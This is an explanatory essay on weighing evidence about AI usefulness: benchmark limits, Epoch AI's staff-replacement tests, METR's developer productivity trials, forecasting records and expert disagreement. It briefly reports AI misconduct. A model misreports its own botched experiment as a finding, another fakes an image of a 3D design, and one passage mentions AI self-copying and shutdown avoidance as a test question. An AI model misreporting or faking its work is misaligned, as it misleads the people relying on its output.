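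Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, adds that developers aim for high benchmark scores, which makes the scores less informative. Similarly, coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test worse at predicting how they will do on anything else. Fodor also complains that benchmark designers seldom check whether models with high scores also do useful work well. In one interview study of 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about models, most doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

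One of Fodor's examples resembles the result with the school questions. On a benchmark of very hard science questions, human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the harder ones. Language models scored about the same on the easier and harder questions. Fodor takes this as a sign that they solve the questions differently from people, perhaps by superficial shortcuts. The first conclusion is reasonable, but an unusual pattern of success doesn't show that a method is superficial. He was also unsure whether FrontierMath problems required any insight from a model, because it only had to produce a number. Models have since proved new theorems, which can't be done by guessing numbers, so there is now much less reason for this doubt in mathematics. These proofs provide little evidence about whether skill in mathematics carries over to office work.

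### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

Epoch AI tested that step directly, using its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models averaged 65%, which means they met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, not that they could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

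Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 65%, the model will almost never meet all 20. At 90% it will meet them all 12% of the time, and at 98% it will do so 67% of the time. A model's average score can therefore rise a long way before it completes many tasks without help, and after that a small improvement greatly increases the number it completes.

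The failures included some that a good researcher would be unlikely to make. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied examples of Epoch's style, but the model included so much information that the chart was hard to read. The models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

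In the November round, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Fable and Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on the real work Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. An employer comparing their benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect this 17-point gap. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, but in research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

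This is strong evidence against using a benchmark score to predict success at a particular job, but it comes from a few tasks at one research group. The averages also look worse than they would across Epoch's whole workload, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A skeptic who quotes the 65% should mention that Epoch excluded this task.

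### What benchmark scores do predict

An enthusiast can reply that benchmark scores are still informative. Models that do well in one field tend to do well in others, so Epoch can sensibly combine many tests into one index. In Lee's figures, Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering were only six points apart on the index's scale. Astra and Fable 5.1, the two models that did best on the real work in the October round, also had the two highest scores in those figures. Epoch AI's February 2026 report *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* predicts that progress on benchmarks of digital work will go along with economic usefulness, but warns that the benchmarks' tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

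Benchmark scores can correlate with performance on a job without predicting it accurately. Suppose three successive models score 30%, 60% and 90% on a benchmark and complete 1%, 5% and 20% of the tasks in a job. The benchmark ranks the models correctly, but anyone who assumes the best model can do 90% of the job overestimates it by 70 percentage points.

The correlation also looks stronger across many generations of models than among the current leaders. A 2023 model is worse than a 2026 model at almost everything, so almost any two tests will rank them the same way. The leaders have similar overall scores, so which one is better for a given job depends on their individual strengths and weaknesses. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) discussed a factor behind benchmark scores that it called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models. A hospital can safely use an index to rule out an old model,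 but a two-point lead is not a good reason to choose one new model over another.

### Estimating an untested task

When the managers predict how the model will do on the doctors' on-call rota, they should make a claim specific enough for someone to check. For example, they could predict that "the head of surgery would accept its weekly on-call rota without changes" rather than that "it can do scheduling", which is too vague.

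The best evidence is then a sample of that task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early attempt at this. The researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, mostly from his own work, to cover the main obstacles that AI faces. Choosing tasks this way is good for finding out what goes wrong, but it can't show how much of the job a model could do. To find that out, the managers should draw at random from last year's on-call rotas.

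People who know the work should grade the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* warns that AI judges share the weaknesses of the AI workers they grade. In one case, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a 3D design, and a judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the design file. Similarly, someone has to check an on-call rota against the doctors' contracts, however neat it looks.

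If the managers want to hand a whole job to a model, they should estimate its performance on each part separately. A ward manager, for example, collects leave requests, writes the rota, finds cover when someone is ill and settles arguments about swaps. A model's success at writing rotas is weak evidence that it can settle arguments. The managers should also test the parts together, because even a well-planned rota won't work if the model copied the wrong holiday dates from an email.

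For tasks they can't test yet, they should widen their uncertainty as the task gets less like the ones they have tested. Suppose that 60 of 100 nurses' rotas passed. The standard deviation from sampling is 4.9 points. The managers can add a second figure for how far success rates typically shift between tasks, based on tasks they have already compared or, failing that, on a guess they write down and later check. If the two sources of error are independent,

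total standard deviation = √(sampling² + shift²)

and a rough 95% range extends about two standard deviations either side of the estimate.

| Task to predict | Assumed shift | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of request | 0 points | 50% to 70% |
| Nurses' rotas under next year's rules | 5 points | 46% to 74% |
| Nurses' rotas at another hospital | 10 points | 38% to 82% |
| Doctors' on-call rotas | 20 points | 20% to 100% |

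The managers should also move the centre of the range if they have a specific reason, such as knowing that doctors' contracts contain more rules. The range for the doctors is so wide that it could include both an enthusiast's forecast and a skeptic's. Testing more nurses' rotas would hardly narrow it. Even with 10,000 of them, it would still run from about 21% to 99%. A random sample of 30 on-call rotas would be far more useful. If 18 of them passed, the same rough rule would give a range of about 42% to 78%.

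## Comparing judgements with measured outcomes

Suppose the head of surgery accepts 18 of the 30 on-call rotas. A month earlier, the enthusiast had predicted "nearly all" and the skeptic "hardly any", but both now remember expecting about 18. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to remember an earlier opinion as closer to the known result than it was. People who remember all their forecasts as roughly right see no reason to change how they forecast.

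Even with a good memory, people usually can't tell whether a model saved them time, because they do a job only once and don't see how long it would have taken without the model. The two people in Wierda's story guessed 30 minutes and five minutes for the plotting code, and neither could check. An experiment can't reveal the missing time for a single job either. But if researchers randomly choose which jobs people do with AI, the difference between the average times with and without it shows how much time AI saves or adds overall.

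### Sixteen programmers and a coin

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report an experiment of this kind that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

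Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they had spent on each. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

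The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative change means faster work.

| | Change in time | A job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
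| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured change ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the programmers were wrong by 22 percentage points about work they had just done. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell fairly well which jobs would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

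The written forecasts also improved the measurement. In a simple comparison of averages, jobs took 34% longer when AI was allowed. But the programmers' forecasts suggested that random assignment had left the AI group with slightly harder jobs, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

Screen recordings may explain why the programmers felt faster than they were. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. The blogger Goedecke notes that many of them found the work easier and that 69% kept using the tool after the study. Perhaps they mistook less effort for less time, though nobody tested this. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown itself, since people who expect AI to help will keep using it on tasks where it doesn't. They also found signs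 that AI helped less when programmers knew the code very well.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other programmers, smaller projects or later models. In a post about how to present the result, METR (2025) said that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". METR still put the slowdown in the title of the main chart, because its staff didn't want their own high opinion of AI to determine which result readers noticed.

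### The people who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The programmers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 and gave reasons not to rely on them (METR, 2026).

| | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
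| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so by themselves they don't rule out that AI made no difference. A larger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

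Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so the total falls from 10,000 minutes to 8,000, a saving of 20%. If the programmer withholds 30 of the jobs that AI would halve from a trial, the remaining 70 take 7,000 minutes by hand and 6,500 with AI, and the measured saving is about 7%. Losing the programmers who gain most from AI also lowers the measured saving.

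This argument assumes that the people and jobs missing from the trial would have gained more. That assumption rests on the programmers' expectations, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the assumption some support. It estimated a time saving of 6% across all jobs and 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their expectations seem to have contained some information.

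Other problems make the figures harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One programmer completed none of the jobs that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others started an unrelated job while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long either had taken. METR thinks programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change.

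### How both sides stretched the results

According to *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026), the version of the 2025 result that spread online was that AI slows experienced developers down. That version leaves out the date and the fact that the developers were working on large, familiar projects. Fortune used the trial in an article about workplace productivity in general. In July 2026, five months after METR's update, Sina published *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a headline that means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus suggested that people might be imagining their gains, but also quoted METR's warnings about who had taken part.

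Enthusiasts did the same with the follow-up. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten people, its confidence interval included a 9% slowdown, and METR had said the data were unreliable.

The arithmetic in both claims is also wrong. If jobs take 19% longer, a programmer finishes 84% as many per hour (1 / 1.19 ≈ 0.84), a drop of 16%. If jobs take 18% less time, the programmer finishes 22% more per hour (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

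Corrections don't always reach the people who heard the original result. In Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger remembered the 2025 trial being "all over the place" but had only just come across the February update.

### Later evidence on programming

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. One of its researchers took 5,305 records of seven colleagues working with Claude Code in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13, which METR (2026) treats as a loose upper limit. The overall gain is likely to be smaller because people use AI on tasks that suit it, take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and spend part of the day on other work. Someone who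 codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median answers were that AI made people three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more, and were confident that the two whose published work they could see had exaggerated. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time, though in different people and on a different scale.

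Work is harder to exaggerate when there is a record of it. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours to write by hand on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates also came from a language model, and Epoch treats them as an upper limit on the time saved.

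More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but not all of the gain reached the firms' output, partly because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests on one benchmark.

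The largest claims concern AI companies themselves. In November 2026, after 11 weeks of investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check much of this because, at Anthropic's request, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

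This evidence makes it unlikely that AI still slows most programmers down, but how much it speeds them up is very uncertain. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so a skeptic who quotes it in late 2026 is describing older tools.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Unlike the programmers and outside experts in METR's first trial, who expected too much of AI, forecasters in 2022 expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts that year to predict threats to humanity, along with nearer events that would show how accurate they were. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the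 world's best school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, though the gold medals were unofficial.

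Both groups gave less than 50% to all four outcomes. That is stronger evidence of a bad forecast than a single surprise, since an event with a probability of 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's earlier contests, held between 2021 and 2023, where AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. The experts improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

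The forecasters of 2022 weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed.

### Forecasts for 2025

A group with much higher expectations of AI predicted its progress more accurately, though over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

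| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
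| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters erred in both directions, whereas someone who had dismissed them as enthusiasts would have expected them to overestimate everything. Their predictions were very close on two of the five benchmarks, a little high on one and too low on two, including Cybench, which they underestimated by 20 points. They predicted only about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later.

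This doesn't show that the survey's readers were better forecasters than the superforecasters of 2022. The readers had to forecast only one year ahead, and some of them knew about OpenAI's o3, a new model that had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

### What a track record can prove

Forecasts about AI tend to come true or fail together. On each of the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. But improvements in language models contributed to all four. If one outcome had guaranteed the other three, the combined ratio would be no more than about 4 to 1.

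An overall score can also hide poor accuracy on one subject. Across all questions with known answers, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, even though superforecasters did worse on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so the no-change rule would get those right without any insight. Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably, with the group's median about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.

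Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still misjudge how useful models will be, since a score is a poor guide to success at a job. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more *impressive* as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more *useful* only as fast as people with long timelines do. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness, because customers paid far more than even this optimistic group had expected. But revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since customers can pay for tools that disappoint them.

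So far, these records are little help in deciding whose views of the distant future to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The next large set of answers is due in 2030, and the institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will add more.

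### Scoring two forecasters

The hospital managers can keep a record on a much smaller scale. Each entry needs a claim, a deadline, a probability, the date of the forecast, and the name of the person who will decide whether the claim came true. They can add a new forecast when they change their minds, but they shouldn't edit the old one.

To compare forecasts, they can use the Brier score, the average of

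(p − o)²

where p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose they make five forecasts about the next three months.

| Claim | Enthusiast | Skeptic | Happened? | Enthusiast's score | Skeptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 of 100 nurses' rotas pass | 80% | 30% | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
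| The head of surgery accepts at least 15 of 30 on-call rotas | 90% | 40% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| The model points out at least nine of ten understaffed weeks | 70% | 20% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Ward managers spend less time on rotas with the model | 90% | 50% | No | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| No rota includes an invented nurse | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The enthusiast scores slightly better, but both would have done better by saying 50% every time. If a single invented nurse had appeared, the enthusiast's average would have been 0.44 and the skeptic's 0.30, so five forecasts are far too few to show who has the better judgement. Averaging their two probabilities for each claim gives a score of 0.28, better than either forecaster's own score.

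The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability q and says p, the score they should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected squared error is lowest when the stated probability p equals the believed probability q. A person who believes 70% and says so should expect 0.21, while saying 100% would raise this to 0.30. If the managers scored the distance between p and the outcome o without squaring it, the same person should expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so both managers would have an incentive to exaggerate.

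Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they paid their outside experts using an improper scoring rule. The payment fell with the square of the error but stopped at zero, so an expert lost no more money by being wildly wrong than by being moderately wrong and had little reason to account for unlikely extremes.

A Brier score doesn't mean much unless you know how hard the questions were. Metaculus once responded to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which rested partly on a score of 0.207. A forecaster who says 71% every time, and is right 71% of the time, gets about the same score. That score would be excellent if nobody could have known more about the questions, but poor if a little research would have settled them. The managers should therefore compare scores only on claims that both of them forecast.

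To test the claim about time, ward managers could list their rotas in advance, forecast how long each will take, and flip a coin for each one to decide whether to use the model. One person's results would be too imprecise to be very useful. METR's first trial, with 246 jobs, gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, and 25 jobs that varied as much would give one more than 100 points wide. If 20 ward managers each timed 12 rotas, they would have 240, about as many as METR had jobs. They should also record every rota that somebody left off the list or abandoned after the coin ruled out the model, because jobs like those made METR's second trial much less useful.

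## Why experts disagree and how far discussion moves them

The managers will need months to build a useful record of forecasts, and the hospital may have to decide sooner. They could ask outside experts, but experts on AI disagree too. Counting how many are on each side won't help much until the managers know what the disagreement is about.

### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose one expert advises the hospital to let the model write the doctors' on-call rotas and another advises against it. Their disagreement has at least five possible causes, and the managers can check each one.

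| Source | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | One has seen 200 of the model's rotas and the other has seen three | Show both experts the same rotas |
| Different meanings | One calls a rota good if it breaks no rule, the other only if the doctors accept it | Have both mark the same ten rotas |
| Different readings of the same evidence | Both know that 18 of 30 rotas passed, but one blames the prompt | Ask how probable that result would be if the model were good, and if it weren't |
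| Different forecasts of consequences | Both expect 90% to pass, but one thinks staff will stop checking them | Ask both to suppose that 90% pass, then forecast what happens next |
| Different values | Both expect fewer errors and fewer planning jobs, but one cares more about the jobs | Give both the same forecast and ask what the hospital should do |

Experts who mark the same rota differently can't tell what else they disagree about until they check what each of them means by their terms. Time horizons often cause this kind of confusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. The model usually finishes them much faster. The person is also assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows it well.

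METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how unequal access to evidence can divide people. Readers may doubt its conclusion simply because they haven't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed, which the company said could help competitors. But full access wouldn't guarantee agreement. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

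Sometimes people who seem to disagree are answering different questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Four weeks later, Naam argued that influential forecasts had predicted far too much progress. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, were more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Both writers could be right, since AI can progress faster than most people expected and much more slowly than the boldest scenario.

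### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

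| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters and two domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median probability of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
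| Median year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptical group did not doubt that AI would become very capable, but they doubted that it would cause a catastrophe this century. The two groups gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. They disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

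The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The discussion was not the only cause. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussion, so the size of the arguments' effect is unknown.

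### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

The participants also looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their beliefs about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

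That seems very little for eight weeks' work, but the institute points out that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would settle their disagreement. If one existed, they would probably disagree less already. The hospital managers can see why by working out how a test would change their own beliefs. Suppose the enthusiast thinks it 70% likely that the model could take over all the hospital's rotas within a year, and the skeptic thinks it 20% likely. They consider a trial on one ward.

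| | Enthusiast | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| **Both think the trial has a 50% chance of success** | | | |
| After a success | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| After a failure | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| **The enthusiast thinks success 90% likely, the skeptic 10%** | | | |
| After a success | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| After a failure | 25% | 15% | 10 points |

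If they agree about how likely the trial is to succeed, they should still expect a 50-point gap afterwards. Each person's expected belief after the trial equals their present belief, so the expected difference between them stays the same, as long as no result would make the skeptic the more confident of the two. If they expect opposite results, one of them will be very surprised, and the gap will shrink to ten points whichever result occurs.

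A near-term test is therefore most useful to people who disagree about the near-term result. The institute found that most of its participants' disagreement was not about near-term results. Learning more about familiar topics, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years and its progress in many abilities, would do little to resolve it. The concerned participants would learn most from research into making AI safe, while the skeptical ones would learn most from new lethal technologies or from seeing an AI try to gain power.

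### A forecast of faster AI research

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up at least threefold before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. To count as a threefold acceleration, effective compute had to grow at least as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

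The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR concluded that learning whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of this disagreement.

That is true only if the AI succeeds. Superforecasters who would rise to 18% after a success should fall below 8% after a failure. If we treat each median as one person's belief and suppose both groups thought success 30% likely, a failure would lower the superforecasters to about 4% and leave the experts near 20%. The gap would grow from 12 points to about 16.

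Even when the groups agreed on how fast AI would progress, they disagreed widely about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. A gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. This may be partly because they understood the acceleration differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, while superforecasters were divided on that. The medians could easily have come out differently, because there were so few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

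Later evidence hasn't settled the pilot's main question. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's Anthropic assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). The assessment estimates that recent progress was twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. The pilot used an earlier baseline and a different measure, so even a threefold speed-up in the assessment wouldn't necessarily be a threefold acceleration by the pilot's definition.

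### What carries over to present abilities

The adversarial collaboration concerned a catastrophe that might happen decades from now, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly. We therefore can't use its 5% figure to predict how much a rota test would reduce the disagreement between two hospital managers. The managers can get the result next week, and if they expect different outcomes, the test could remove most of their disagreement.

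The method does apply to other disagreements. Both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for their disagreement. Each participant also had to say which observable result would change their mind, and by how much. The skeptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said real demonstrations would move them. Someone who is skeptical about rotas for the same reason should ask for a demonstration instead of another meeting.

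### A panel of 339 experts

A small debate can't show how widely experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists who answer five or six forecasting questions about once a month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. The experts typically spend 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing.

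For many questions, the experts give a range as well as a best guess. Murphy and colleagues can therefore separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree, using the formula

total variance = average variance of each expert's forecast + variance of the experts' central estimates

Suppose one expert predicts that 40% of the on-call rotas will pass and another predicts 60%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of ten points. The average variance within the forecasts is 100. The two predictions are each ten points from their mean of 50%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

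The panel's real forecasts had nearly the same split, with 49% of the variance coming from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. If discussion brought all the experts to the same central estimate but left each as unsure as before, the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall by only about 30%.

The disagreement is still large. A quarter of the experts said that drugs discovered with AI would bring in 10% or less of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter said 50% or more. Profession explains little of this kind of disagreement. The differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant, so replacing experts from one profession with experts from another wouldn't give the managers a clearer answer.

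### When 23% is not a probability

One result from the panel led to a dispute about wording. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will get 23% of the vote in a two-person race, the candidate's chance of winning is close to zero. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should also give the same answer as one whose best guess is 23% but who has little confidence in it. By early December 2025, the researchers had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

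The critics also thought the slow scenario already involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no option for less progress. One of the researchers replied that "best match" covered slower futures too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Some of the disagreement about 2030 may therefore be about what AI could do in 2025.

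The format of an answer can affect estimates even more than the wording. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

These surveys are mostly about the future, so they only indirectly show what experts think of present models. The panel's second survey came close to asking about this directly. It listed possible cognitive limitations of AI, but asked what share of the experts would consider each one serious at the end of 2030. It would be more useful here to ask experts how a named model will do on 30 particular tasks, and then test the model on those tasks.

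### Nine months of news

In spring 2026, the panel repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average ratings of people who answered both times.

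| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

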